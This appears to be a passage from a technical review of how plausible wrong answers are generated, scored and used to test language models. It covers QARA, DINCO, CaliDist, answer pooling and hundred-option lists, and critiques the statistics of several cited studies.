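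How often students choose a wrong answer is a slightly different measure from PlausibleQA's "more likely to be correct". *Generating Plausible Distractors for Multiple-Choice Questions via Student Choice Prediction* (2025) prompts a model to act as a teacher and pick the distractor that students are more likely to choose. For instance, the 9 in Han's question about primes tempts students who have made one particular mistake but does not look right to anyone else.

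Models are not very good at predicting such choices. In *FoundationalASSIST*, Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026) tested four open models, including PlausibleQA's grader, Llama-3.3-70B, against the recorded answers of 5,000 school pupils to mathematics questions. The models correctly identified the wrong option pupils chose most often 47.9% of the time, compared with 35.8% for random guessing. They did 15 percentage points worse than guessing at identifying the wrong option pupils chose least often. If the same holds for factual questions, low plausibility scores are less trustworthy than high ones.

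In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) examined whether people and models fall for the same wrong answers. They collected 3,202 four-option questions, each answered by at least 50 students. Within each question, they compared the share of students who chose each distractor with the probability that a model assigned to it. For five Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the average correlation was between 0.28 and 0.37 when the model was given all the options and picked a letter. It was only 0.13 to 0.18 when they used the model's probability for the text of each answer on its own.

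The models agreed with students more when they answered wrongly. In about 49% to 59% of these cases, they chose the students' most common wrong answer, compared with the 33% expected if wrong answers were spread evenly over three distractors. But the distractor that misleads people is often not the one that misleads a model, so a tester has to decide which kind of plausibility the test needs.

### Competition between options inside a model

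For a test of models, the obvious measure is the probability that a model gives each option. *Entropy* condenses these probabilities into one number that is high when they are even and zero when one option has them all:

H = −Σ p_i log p_i.

With natural logarithms, the entropy over four options has a maximum of log 4, or 1.39, when the model gives each option the same probability. A model that puts 99% on one option and 1% on another has an entropy of 0.06.

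*KNIGHT* (Amanlou, Shafiee Moghaddam and colleagues, 2026) uses entropy to check whether distractors compete with the key. GPT-4o-mini writes four-option questions from a network of linked Wikipedia facts, and level 3 questions follow longer chains of facts than level 1 questions. A small model, LLaMA-3.2-3B, then answers them.

| Subject | Entropy, level 1 | Entropy, level 3 | Accuracy, level 1 | Accuracy, level 3 |
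|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.013 | 0.049 | 86.8% | 66.3% |
| Biology | 0.019 | 0.028 | 86.2% | 66.5% |
| Mathematics | 0.023 | 0.083 | 84.3% | 79.0% |

Entropy rose and accuracy fell in all three subjects, as Amanlou and colleagues expected, but the entropies are tiny. On the level 3 history questions, LLaMA was wrong a third of the time with an average entropy of 0.049, so it must have been confident in a distractor on most of the questions it missed. Entropy is as low when the model gives a distractor nearly all the probability as when it gives the distractor almost none. Mathematics at level 3 had the highest entropy of the six sets, yet LLaMA did better on it than on history or biology at the same level, so entropy needs to be read together with accuracy.

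The 2026 study by Mozafari and colleagues applies entropy to plausibility scores instead. It divides each wrong answer's score by the total, computes the entropy H of these shares, and divides H by the logarithm of the number of answers so that the result lies between 0 and 1. Scores of 4, 2 and 1 for New York, Chicago and Memphis give 0.87, and scores of 40, 1 and 1 give 0.20. The result depends only on how even the scores are, so ten implausible answers that all score 5 get the maximum difficulty rating, as do ten plausible ones that all score 90. Entropy still predicted difficulty better than the average score did on all four datasets.

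High entropy can also result from a faulty answer key. One question asks for the types of skiing at the 2018 Winter Olympics, and its key gives "freestyle skiing" as the answer. The wrong answers included alpine skiing and cross-country, which were plausible because they are also correct. Their scores were high and nearly equal, so the method rated the question as hard, but every model answered it correctly.

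Experts can try to predict a distractor's appeal before any model sees it. *Chronologic*'s question-writers marked the distractors they expected to be most appealing, and these beat the true answer about two-thirds of the time. One question asks how an American army engineer would have compared two kinds of coastal gun in 1861. Its marked distractor, written by Claude Opus 5, had a strength of 1.34 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 1.40 and 4.33 for the two genuine passages. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a judge would prefer the first genuine passage to the distractor 51% of the time, and the second 95% of the time.

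The experts' foresight may explain less of the two-thirds figure than it seems to. Most of the marked distractors were machine-written, and a modern model can assign a higher probability to modern-sounding prose than to a genuine nineteenth-century passage. When the test measured probabilities, marked distractors scored higher than the true answer 64% of the time, compared with 55% for other machine-written distractors and 39% for those written by people. In a second test, models wrote their own answers and an AI judge compared them with the distractors. Marked distractors won 69% of the time and other machine-written ones 35%, a much wider gap, though the judge's instructions may have favoured the marked ones.

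### Closeness in meaning

Some measures ignore choices and probabilities and use only the closeness of a wrong answer to the right one. In a story, distance along the text can serve as a proxy for closeness. Chavan and Mostow (2025), in *Testing Cross-Lingual Text Comprehension in LLMs Using Next Sentence Prediction*, showed models 3 to 10 sentences from a children's story and asked which of two sentences came next. The wrong answer was a sentence from 2 to 10 places further on. They wrote 10,000 such questions in each of three languages and tested GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA 3 70B, which are all old models now.

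In English, all three models scored about 81%. The distractor's distance predicted their errors better than any other feature, and nearby sentences misled them most. Chavan and Mostow also measured how similar each sentence was in meaning to the story so far, and how improbable it was there according to a language model. More distant sentences were less similar and generally more improbable, and errors were most common when the two options scored about the same on these measures. In Hausa, which has far less training text, the distractor's length predicted the answers of Gemini and LLaMA better than its distance did.

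A nearby sentence may mislead a model because it would make an acceptable continuation. One passage explains how air holds up a plane and ends with the narrator saying that flying in an airplane is the closest they can get to flying. The correct continuation is "Have you ever been in an airplane?", but all three models chose "We are speeding along the runway." Chavan and Mostow attribute the error to the models missing a shift towards conversation, and both of their measures favoured the correct one. Many human readers would probably accept either sentence.

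## Asking a model to judge one wrong answer at a time

If every wrong answer has a plausibility score, a tester can penalise a model more for accepting New York as the American capital than for accepting Memphis. Mozafari and colleagues do this with a measure called question-answering robustness assessment, or QARA. They tried it on 1,000 questions from PlausibleQA, each with ten wrong answers.

### The QARA score

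1. The model answers every question in its own words, and the tester keeps only the questions it gets right. Mozafari and colleagues think it unfair to test robustness on a question that the model cannot answer.
2. For each remaining question, the tester shows the model one wrong answer at a time and asks "Is answer correct?"
3. The tester adds up the plausibility scores of the wrong answers that the model rejected and divides by the total for all ten.
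4. The QARA score is the average of these results over the remaining questions.

Let P(c) be the plausibility score of a wrong answer c, and let χ(c) be 1 if the model says "No" to it and 0 if the model says "Yes". The robustness on a question q is then

R(q) = Σ P(c) χ(c) / Σ P(c).

Suppose a question has three wrong answers with scores of 90, 50 and 10, and the model accepts only the first. Its robustness is (50 + 10)/150, or 0.40, although it rejected two of the three answers (0.67). If it had accepted only the third, its robustness would be 140/150, or 0.93.

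The weights matter only within a question, because R(q) divides by that question's total. A question whose ten wrong answers all score 5 counts as much in the average as one whose ten wrong answers all score 90, though the answers scoring 5 are much easier to reject.

Mozafari and colleagues tested five models, all released in 2024. They also report a success rate, the percentage of questions that a model both knows and is robust on.

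| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 46.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 36.4% |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 34.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 33.1% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 30.2% |

The large Qwen model scored higher than the small one, and LLaMA 3.1 70B scored higher than the 8B version, but the smallest model tested came first by almost ten points. The definition of the success rate leaves unclear whether a model must reject all ten wrong answers to count as robust, and whether the percentage is of all the questions or only of those the model can answer correctly.

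QARA scores were lower on hard questions than on easy ones. They also fell as the wrong answers became more plausible, across plausibility bands of 0–33, 34–66 and 67–100. The second result is good evidence that the plausibility scores identify wrong answers that models are more likely to accept, since a model with a fixed tendency to answer "No" would do equally well in every band.

Mozafari and colleagues found almost no correlation between QARA and ordinary accuracy (−0.28 to 0.10) and concluded that QARA measures something independent. If they correlated the scores of the five models, as seems likely, the sample is too small to support that conclusion. With five models, even a rank correlation of 0.9 would miss the usual 5% threshold for significance.

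### A model that always says "No"

The formula uses only wrong answers, so a model that says "No" to everything has a robustness of 1 on every question and a perfect QARA score of 1.0. This follows from the formula, though Mozafari and colleagues do not discuss it. Keeping only the questions that the model can answer does not prevent this, because a model could write "Washington" when asked for the capital and still say "No" when shown "Washington". *GeoContext* (2026), which tests whether models that read images can check claims about a location, avoids raw accuracy for this reason.

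A tendency to answer "No" might explain why the smallest model came first. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models yes/no questions about words such as "might" and "probably". One question says that Savir might be at a party and asks whether it is true that he probably will be. On positively worded questions like this one, Llama 3.2 3B was right 93.1% of the time when the answer was "No" and 23.4% of the time when it was "Yes". Llama 3.1 8B, which had the lowest success rate in PlausibleQA, showed little of this tendency, scoring 50.4% when the answer was "No" and 44.5% when it was "Yes". Claude Opus 4.7, a far stronger model, scored 87.0% and 89.2%.

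These were questions of logic, and a model's leaning can change with the task. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) gave five models questions about legal texts, first as a choice between two named options and then as yes/no questions. In English, all five chose the second option more often once it was called "No". Llama 3.1 8B, the model with little leaning on the logic questions, went from choosing it 479 times out of 3,394 to 1,391 times. Four of the five still gave extra "No" answers when Braun asked whether they disagreed, which reverses the meaning of "No". A tester therefore has to measure a model's leaning on the same questions used to measure its robustness.

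### Asking about the key as well

The simplest fix is to have the model judge the correct answer in the same way as the wrong ones and report two error rates: how often it accepts a wrong answer and how often it rejects the correct one. The first rate is 1 minus the QARA score, so it can keep its plausibility weights. Pooling all the verdicts into a single accuracy would not work, because with ten wrong answers and one correct answer per question, a model that always says "No" is right 10 times out of 11.

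Hasan and colleagues report the lower of the model's two accuracies, the one on questions where "Yes" is correct and the one on questions where "No" is. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores about 0.5. Another solution comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate how well an observer can tell two things apart from how readily the observer says "yes". Let H be the share of keys that the model accepts and F the share of wrong answers that it accepts. With the formulas given in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models act, the two quantities are

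d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.95) = 1.64. A higher d′ means that the model separates right from wrong answers better. A positive c means that it leans towards "No", and a negative c means that it leans towards "Yes".

The two models in this made-up example have opposite leanings.

| Model | Keys accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Lower accuracy | d′ | c |
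|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 30% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 2.17 | −0.56 |
| B | 50% | 3% | 0.97 | 0.50 | 1.88 | 0.94 |
| Always "No" | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0 | undefined | undefined |

Model B rejects half of the right answers and is a worse judge than model A by both of the other measures. It looks much more robust than model A when the models are scored only on wrong answers.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, had Google's Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 TriviaQA questions and then judge its own answers. The model answered 75.5% of the questions correctly. It accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, so it leaned strongly towards "Yes".

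In another experiment, Gemma judged answers it had not written. Its d′ was 5.08 when the wrong answers were unrelated to the question and 2.57 when they were plausible. By the formulas above, it accepted fewer than 1% of the unrelated answers and about 31% of the plausible ones. This result, which takes the leaning into account, supports the QARA finding that models resist plausible wrong answers less well.

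### A different set of questions for each model

QARA has a second fault, which asking about the key does not fix. It tests each model only on the questions that the model answered correctly, so a more accurate model is tested on more of the hard questions, where all five models were less robust.

This can give a worse model a higher score. Suppose a small model knows 300 easy questions and 50 hard ones, with an average robustness of 0.90 on the easy questions and 0.60 on the hard ones. Its QARA score is (300 × 0.90 + 50 × 0.60)/350, or 0.86. A large model knows 400 easy questions and 300 hard ones and is more robust on both, at 0.92 and 0.65, but its score is 0.80.

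This may help to explain the success rates, depending on how Mozafari and colleagues calculated them. If the rates are percentages of the questions that each model knows, the small model may have come first because it faced easier questions. If they are percentages of all 1,000 questions, the larger models should have gained from knowing more, and a tendency to answer "No" becomes a more likely explanation.

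A tester could compare two models only on the questions that both answer correctly, or report easy and hard questions separately. The first option makes the comparison fair but narrows it, since the shared questions will mostly be easy for the weaker model.

### When a model rejects its own answer

The first step of QARA treats a correct free-form answer as proof that the model knows the answer. But a model may not accept its own answer when asked whether it is right. Researchers call this *generator–validator disagreement*. Wang and Stengel-Eskin measured it in Qwen3-8B on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, with ten possible answers to each. For only 592 questions, the answer the model was most likely to write was also the one it was most confident in when asked about each answer separately.

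*Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) defines full agreement as a model accepting exactly the answers it believes to be valid and giving every other answer no chance of being written. Models fall short of this on other kinds of task too. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) tested ten models and describes a Gemini 2.5 model that gave the six-yard line as an example of something with a list of attributes, then judged, when asked to check, that it lacked at least one of them.

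In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied how the disagreement arises. They trained eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on invented facts, for example that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. During further training on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce the right answer sooner than the ability to recognise it.

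The same pattern appeared in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Davidson and colleagues asked them about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. When an event was old or little written about, the models could often verify a fact they could not state. QARA drops every question of this kind, but robustness may matter most on these questions for someone who uses a model to check answers.

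Davidson and colleagues also replaced the answers to some of the invented facts and trained the models on the new versions. When asked open questions, the models gave the new answer and almost never the old one. But they still accepted the old answer when shown it, and they accepted the new one too. An outdated answer can therefore be an effective distractor even if a model no longer gives it.

### Dividing by the total confidence

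A yes/no verdict also doesn't show how sure the model is. Wang and Stengel-Eskin ask for the model's confidence instead and use wrong answers to correct it, a method they call DINCO (Distractor-Normalized Coherence). In the Kang Ji-hwan example, the model gives 60% confidence to each of two birth years. Dividing each figure by their total, 120%, gives 50% for each year.

They reason that a model's stated confidence in an answer is its underlying confidence multiplied by some factor β, which is large when the model knows little about the subject and is easily swayed by whatever it reads in the prompt. They assume that β is about the same for all the competing answers to a question. Since exactly one of these answers is true, the underlying confidences should add up to 1, so the stated ones should add up to β:

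corrected confidence in c₀ = f(c₀) / β, where β = max(1, Σ f(c)).

Here f(c) is the stated confidence in answer c, and the sum covers the model's own answer c₀ and the distractors. The minimum of 1 ensures the correction never raises a confidence. Without it, a model that doubted every answer on the list would appear more confident than it was.

In DINCO, the model writes the distractors itself, usually as the answers it was most likely to give, and then judges each one in a separate prompt. If one prompt listed them all, the model could make the percentages add up to 100 by simple arithmetic, and the inconsistency would disappear.

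Some distractors overlap, so a small language model checks which answers imply or contradict one another. DINCO then multiplies each distractor's confidence by two weights between 0 and 1. The first weight is low if other answers on the list mean the same thing, and the second is low if the distractor does not contradict the model's own answer.

One TriviaQA question asks what Carla kept in her cello case in the James Bond film *The Living Daylights*. Qwen3-8B answered "A gun", with a confidence of 1.00. It also gave 1.00 to a bomb and to a stash of drugs, 0.99 to a jar of pickles and 0.92 to a set of keys. A jar of pickled gherkins was also on the list, so each jar counted for about half. "A secret weapon" counted for almost nothing, because a gun is a secret weapon. The total was 5.91, which reduced the confidence in "A gun" to 0.17. That is arguably too low, since the answer key gives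 "A machine gun".

GPT-4.1 was no more consistent when asked how many years Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït served as Mufti of Tunisia. The correct answer is 3, but GPT-4.1 answered 2 with full confidence. It was also fully confident in 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9. DINCO reduced the model's confidence in 2 to 0.10.

### Is it suggestibility?

Wang and Stengel-Eskin attribute the excess to suggestibility. They tested this by comparing Qwen3-8B's total confidence on questions it answered correctly with its total on questions it got wrong. If the model recognised that it didn't know the answers, the total should be lower on the questions it got wrong. If it held firm misconceptions, the totals should be similar, with one answer drawing most of the confidence in either case. If it was suggestible, the total should be higher on the questions it got wrong.

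The mean and median totals were higher for wrongly answered questions, although some of these questions had totals near 0. GPT-4.1 showed the same tendency on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, and so did models judging claims in biographies they had written.

Suggestibility could explain these results, but so could a tendency to answer "Yes" whenever the model is unsure, regardless of what it has just read. To tell the two apart, a tester would need to know how confident the model was in a claim before seeing it. DINCO's correction works the same way under either explanation, because it only requires the excess confidence to be similar across the competing answers.

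### How much DINCO helps

The full method averages the corrected confidence with the share of the model's answers that agree when it answers the same question several times. Because the confidence is based on the model's judgments rather than the answers it writes, the two measures often differ, and each can reveal errors missed by the other.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin measure calibration with the *expected calibration error*. They sort answers into ten groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A model that was always 90% confident and right 60% of the time would have an error of 0.30.

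| Model | Dataset | Stated confidence | Repeated answers | Corrected confidence | DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.240 | 0.236 | 0.171 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | TriviaQA | 0.387 | 0.233 | 0.084 | 0.177 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | TriviaQA | 0.189 | 0.065 | 0.168 | 0.044 |
| Gemma-3-4B | TriviaQA | 0.300 | 0.303 | 0.218 | 0.121 |
| GPT-4.1 | SimpleQA | 0.547 | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.089 |
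| Gemini 2.5 Flash | SimpleQA | 0.409 | 0.170 | 0.105 | 0.088 |

DINCO had the lowest error of the four for every model except Qwen3-1.7B, which did better with the corrected confidence alone. Qwen3-8B had a higher error with 100 repeated answers per question than with DINCO, which used only five distractors and five repeated answers. Removing the check for overlapping distractors raised the error of Qwen3-8B's corrected confidence from 0.171 to 0.358.

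DINCO's gains are smaller over one alternative that takes little compute, which is to use the probability the model assigned to its answer while writing it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, this method had an error of 0.098, close to DINCO's 0.088. For GPT-4.1, its error was much higher, at 0.263, but it was about as good as DINCO at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones.

Many commercial models do not provide these probabilities, so Wang and Stengel-Eskin also tried a version of DINCO in which the model lists the distractors and states its confidence as a percentage. This version made GPT-4.1's confidence more realistic on average, with an error of 0.161, but slightly worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 60.5% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the uncorrected confidence.

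### Suggesting a wrong answer

Jawad and Caragea (2026), in *CaliDist*, record the model's answer and confidence first and suggest wrong answers afterwards. They work with classification tasks, which have a fixed list of labels, and make at least one suggestion for each label that the model did not choose. A suggestion can take one of three forms:

- an assertion, such as "Wikipedia claims the answer is" followed by a wrong label
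- a question, such as "Do you think the answer could be" followed by the label
- a misleading sentence inside the text that the model has to classify, such as "This sentence contradicts the premise."

Two numbers summarise the reaction. Prediction instability, μ, adds up the model's confidence in every answer that differs from its first one and divides by the number of suggestions. Confidence instability, δ, is the gap between the model's first confidence and its average confidence after the suggestions. The two combine into a reliability score:

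λ = (1 − μ) / (δ + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose a model is 90% confident at first and is then given three suggestions. It keeps its answer twice, at 90% and 80% confidence, and switches once, at 60%. Then μ is 0.60/3, or 0.20, the average confidence is 0.77, δ is 0.13 and λ is 6. CaliDist rescales λ to run from 0 to 10, uses an S-shaped curve to convert it to a factor between 0 and 1, and multiplies the first confidence by that factor. It fits the curve to 200 questions with known answers. The method can only lower a confidence, so it suits models that are usually overconfident.

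Switching answers after being told that Wikipedia disagrees can be reasonable, but it was associated with wrong first answers. When μ was 0.2 or less, the models' first answers were often right more than 80% to 90% of the time, and their accuracy dropped sharply as μ rose.

Jawad and Caragea report that CaliDist cut the average calibration error from 23% to 7% across seven datasets and six models. Four of the models were small open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the other two were GPT-4o-Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both old by 2026. For Qwen3-8B, the error fell from 26.3% to between 3.8% and 5.2%, depending on the form of the suggestion.

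Some of the gain probably comes from fitting a curve to known answers, a step that the methods based on repeated answers lack. Jawad and Caragea also compared CaliDist with two standard corrections that use the same 200 questions but no suggestions. On one dataset, where Llama-3.1-8B was already well calibrated, CaliDist's error was 2.8%, compared with 3.3% and 3.5% for the two corrections. On another, it was 2.5%, compared with 4.3% and 3.7%. The suggestions seem to help, but much less than the headline figures imply.

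Those results use the probabilities behind the model's answers, but CaliDist can also correct the confidence a model states. On five of the datasets, correcting stated confidence cut the average error from 18.0% to about 10% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 14.8% to between 6.3% and 8.0% for Qwen3-8B. The two commercial models, GPT-4o-Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, hardly improved. GPT-4o-Mini's error was 11.9% before the correction and between 10.9% and 12.2% after it, whereas using the probabilities cut its error from 20.6% to between 2.8% and 4.1%.

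The formula for λ may be part of the problem, though Jawad and Caragea do not suggest this. Models tend to give the same few round numbers for their confidence. If a model gives 90% before and after every suggestion, δ is zero and λ becomes enormous, even if the model changed its answer every time. After rescaling, one such case pushes nearly all the ordinary scores down towards 0, where the curve no longer separates them.

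## Placing plausible wrong answers beside the right one

A model can eliminate obviously wrong options and reach the right answer without recognising it. Plausible wrong options make elimination harder, so they test whether the model recognises the right answer.

Mozafari and colleagues compared more and less plausible wrong answers on 1,000 questions from PlausibleQA, balanced by type and difficulty. Each question had four options. Three were wrong answers, either the three most plausible or the three least plausible of the ten that LLaMA had written. The fourth was either the correct answer or "None of them", which made four conditions. The eight models came from the Gemma, LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families, had 2 to 72 billion parameters, and are all old now.

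The models did worse with the most plausible wrong answers than with the least plausible ones. They also did worse when "None of them" was correct than when the right answer was listed, because they tended to choose a wrong answer anyway. The first result supports the plausibility scores, as the QARA results did.

The experiment probably understates how much plausibility matters. Even the bottom three were LLaMA's attempts to answer the question, whereas Hangya and colleagues drew "Ballet" and "6" at random for a question about a European country. Mozafari and colleagues also ranked answers only against others for the same question, so the top three for one question may be less plausible than the bottom three for another.

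### Pooling the options of several questions

A test with several questions about the same text already contains many plausible options. Eltahir and colleagues use these in a method they call *answer pooling*. They take N questions about one text, merge all the options into a single shuffled list, and ask the model to assign an option to every question, using each option at most once. Suppose one question about a history of the United States asks for the capital today and another asks for the capital in 1789. New York is the right answer to the second question and a plausible wrong answer to the first. Pooling puts it in the same list as Washington, even if the first question's own wrong options are as implausible as Memphis.

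Pooling also makes lucky guesses rare. If the list has M options, a model that guesses blindly has M choices for the first question, M − 1 for the second, and so on down to M − N + 1 for the last. Only one of these assignments is fully correct, so the chance of hitting it is

1 / [M × (M − 1) × … × (M − N + 1)] = (M − N)!/M!.

Combining the options from five four-option questions makes a list of 20. A blind guesser would answer all five correctly about once in 1.9 million attempts (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 = 1,860,480), compared with once in 1,024 (4⁵) if the questions were asked separately.

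Pooling adds options and removes none, so a model that picks an option because that option answers the question should be just as accurate on the longer list. This holds only if no other option in the pool also answers the question. For example, a question asking for any former capital would have two right answers if New York and Philadelphia were both on the list.

The main test used 300 groups of five questions from QuALITY, a reading test with long passages. The table gives each model's accuracy with three kinds of list. For the unrelated list, Eltahir and colleagues replaced every wrong option with the right answer to a question from another group.

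| Model | 20 options, unrelated | 4 options, original | 20 options, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.985 | 0.955 | 0.923 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.975 | 0.916 | 0.873 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.913 | 0.863 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.903 | 0.827 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.859 | 0.766 | 0.562 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.761 | 0.704 | 0.467 |

The weaker models generally lost the most when the options were pooled. The elimination credit, which is the difference between the last two columns, is 0.03 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.24 for Qwen2.5-7B.

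The unrelated list is the most important part of the experiment because it tests whether the format caused the loss. A pooled prompt is longer than an ordinary one and asks for five answers at once, but all eleven models scored higher with the unrelated list, which has the same format, than on the original four-option questions. The list also shows that weak options hide part of the gap between models. Qwen2.5-7B trails Gemini 3.8 Flash by 0.22 with the unrelated list and by 0.46 with the pooled originals.

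The contrast was even greater on MMMU-Pro, a test with images and ten options per question. Seven vision models averaged 0.395 on the original questions and 0.277 when the researchers pooled the questions in threes. With thirty options, most of them unrelated to the question, the average was 0.798. The researchers also tried putting only three of each question's nine wrong options into the pool. The resulting list of about a dozen options was easier than the original ten, so particular wrong options must have caused more errors than the length of the list did.

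MMLU-Pro questions don't share texts, so Eltahir and colleagues grouped them by subject and pooled the ten options from each of three questions into one list of thirty. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.898 before pooling and 0.886 after it, a difference too small to interpret. Gemma 4 26B fell from 0.725 to 0.518 and Qwen2.5-7B from 0.426 to 0.250. The best model seems to recognise nearly all the answers it gets right on this test, while the weaker ones rely heavily on choosing only from a question's own options.

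### How much of the loss is elimination

Some of the loss comes from guessing, because a blind guess is right one time in four on an ordinary question but only one time in twenty in the pool. If Qwen2.5-7B had guessed blindly whenever it did not know the answer, its score of 0.704 on QuALITY would mean that it knew 61% of the answers, and it would have scored about 0.63 in the pool. It scored 0.467, so its loss was three times the loss expected from blind guessing. If it could instead rule out two of the three distractors before guessing, it would have known only 41% of the answers, and its pool score would mean that it got one in ten of the others right there.

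Eltahir and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the other questions' answers, which mislead a model once it can no longer find the right answer by elimination. This explanation fits the stronger models. When Gemini 3.6 Flash chose one of a question's own four options from the pool, it was right 90% of the time, almost the same as on the ordinary questions, so nearly all of its drop came from choosing another question's option.

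Choosing options from other questions cannot fully explain the weakest models' losses. In the QuALITY pool, between 82% and 97% of each model's choices were among the question's own four options, so at most 18% went to options from other questions. Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b each lost about 24 points. At least six of those points must have been lost some other way, probably because the models chose the question's own wrong options, which they had avoided when the list was short. Having to sort out which options belong to which question may make a weak model less accurate. The unrelated list can't settle this, because it also removed the question's own wrong options.

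A second comparison, on a set of reading passages from English exams called RACE, supports the same conclusion. The researchers also pooled questions about different passages, so that each question kept its own wrong options but the rest of the list was off topic. Five open models averaged 0.891 on the ordinary questions, 0.716 when the pooled questions were about one passage and 0.775 when they were about different passages. Two-thirds of the loss therefore remained with different passages, although some of it may be due to the prompt having to include several passages. For weak models, the elimination credit is therefore better read as an upper limit on how much elimination helps them.

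Three screening models looked for options in the pool that also answered a question they were not written for, and at least two of the three flagged such an option for 7.5% of the QuALITY questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest model, lost only 3.2 points, so a few ambiguous questions could account for all of its loss. Ambiguity explains less of the loss for weaker models. Gemini 3.6 Flash got all five questions right in 64% of groups before pooling and 52% after, and excluding every group with a flagged question raised the 52% only to 56%.

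Pooling may also change how models rank. On QuALITY, gpt-oss-120b was ahead of Gemma 3 12B by 0.035 on the ordinary questions and behind it by 0.021 in the pool. But regrouping the questions with a different random seed moved scores by up to 0.03, so this reversal may not be real.

Eltahir and colleagues suggest that testers can keep a test hard by enlarging the groups as models improve. When they increased the group size from three questions to six, the share of groups that Qwen3-32B got entirely right fell from 35% to 9%, while its accuracy per question fell from 70% to 64%. Most of the drop in the group score comes from requiring more correct answers per group, because a model that is right 70% of the time gets three questions in a row right about 34% of the time and six about 12% of the time. Larger groups also contain more tempting options, but these added only a little difficulty, as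 the small drop in accuracy per question shows.

With more step-by-step reasoning than the researchers allowed, a model could compare the options one by one, so the elimination credit might be smaller.

### A hundred options

Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, tried much longer lists, asking five models to find the one sentence with a spelling or spacing error in a list of Korean sentences. They used 30 faulty sentences and, for each list length, tested each one 1,000 times with a new random selection of correct sentences. The correct sentences came either from their whole collection or from its simpler half, judged mainly by sentence length and number of clauses.

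With simple sentences, the length of the list made little difference to the best models. Gemini 3 Pro was right 99.98% of the time with four options and 98.98% with a hundred. With sentences from the whole collection, every model's accuracy fell considerably.

| Model | 4 options | 100 options | Prediction for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 85.7% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 71.7% | 41% |
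| A.X 4.0 | 89.0% | 56.6% | 2% |
| HyperCLOVA X Think | 92.6% | 21.2% | 8% |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 81.2% | 14.0% | 0.1% |

Lee and Son conclude that accuracy on short lists can overstate what a model is able to do. That is true of the two models at the bottom, which look respectable with four options. But large drops are to be expected even if each distractor has only a small chance of misleading the model. The last column, which is not from their study, assumes that this chance is the same for every distractor and independent of the others. A model with accuracy A on four options, three of them distractors, would then have accuracy A³³ on 100 options, 99 of them distractors. Every model did better than this, probably because the risk was uneven, with a few difficult sentences causing most of the errors.

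The drop for the two weakest models partly reflects a separate fault, a bias toward the first ten options. HyperCLOVA X Think chose one of these options 53 percentage points more often than the faulty sentence appeared among them, and EXAONE did so 31 points more often. For the other three models, the excess was under 3 points. When Lee and Son lengthened the prompts with irrelevant text without adding options, the Gemini models and A.X 4.0 performed about the same on most lists, so length alone does not explain their losses. The added text affected HyperCLOVA X Think much more, especially when it was in English.

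It is unclear how far these results carry over to factual questions. The distractors were correct sentences, and the model had to find the one sentence with an error, which is a different task from choosing between New York and Washington. All five models are also at least a year old. Still, as with pooling, the strongest models lost little accuracy on a long list unless the options were hard to tell apart.

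### What the options give away

Plausible wrong answers make it harder to choose from a list, but any list that contains the right answer also helps the model. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, compared nine models' answers to factual questions with and without options. On the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, many more answers changed from wrong to right when options were added than the reverse. GPT-4o went from wrong to right on about 1,570 questions and from right to wrong on 137. For the much smaller LLaMA-3-8B, the figures were about 1,340 and 62.

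Chhikara infers from such counts that larger models are more easily distracted, since spoiled answers made up 8.03% of GPT-4o's changes and 4.43% of LLaMA's. But these percentages are shares of all the answers that changed in either direction, most of which were wrong to begin with. Distractors can only spoil an answer that was right without them, so the spoiled answers should be divided by the number each model first got right, which was about 1,500 for GPT-4o and only about 200 for LLaMA.

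| Measure | GPT-4o | LLaMA-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that became wrong | 137 | 62 |
| Share of all changed answers | 8.03% | 4.43% |
| Share of answers right at first | about 9% | about 30% |

The choice of denominator reverses the conclusion. When the options appeared, LLaMA changed its right answers to wrong ones more than three times as often as GPT-4o did. Even these shares probably overstate distraction, because a model that is unsure can give different answers to the same question on different attempts. A tester would have to repeat the free-form question to learn how many right answers change without any distractors.

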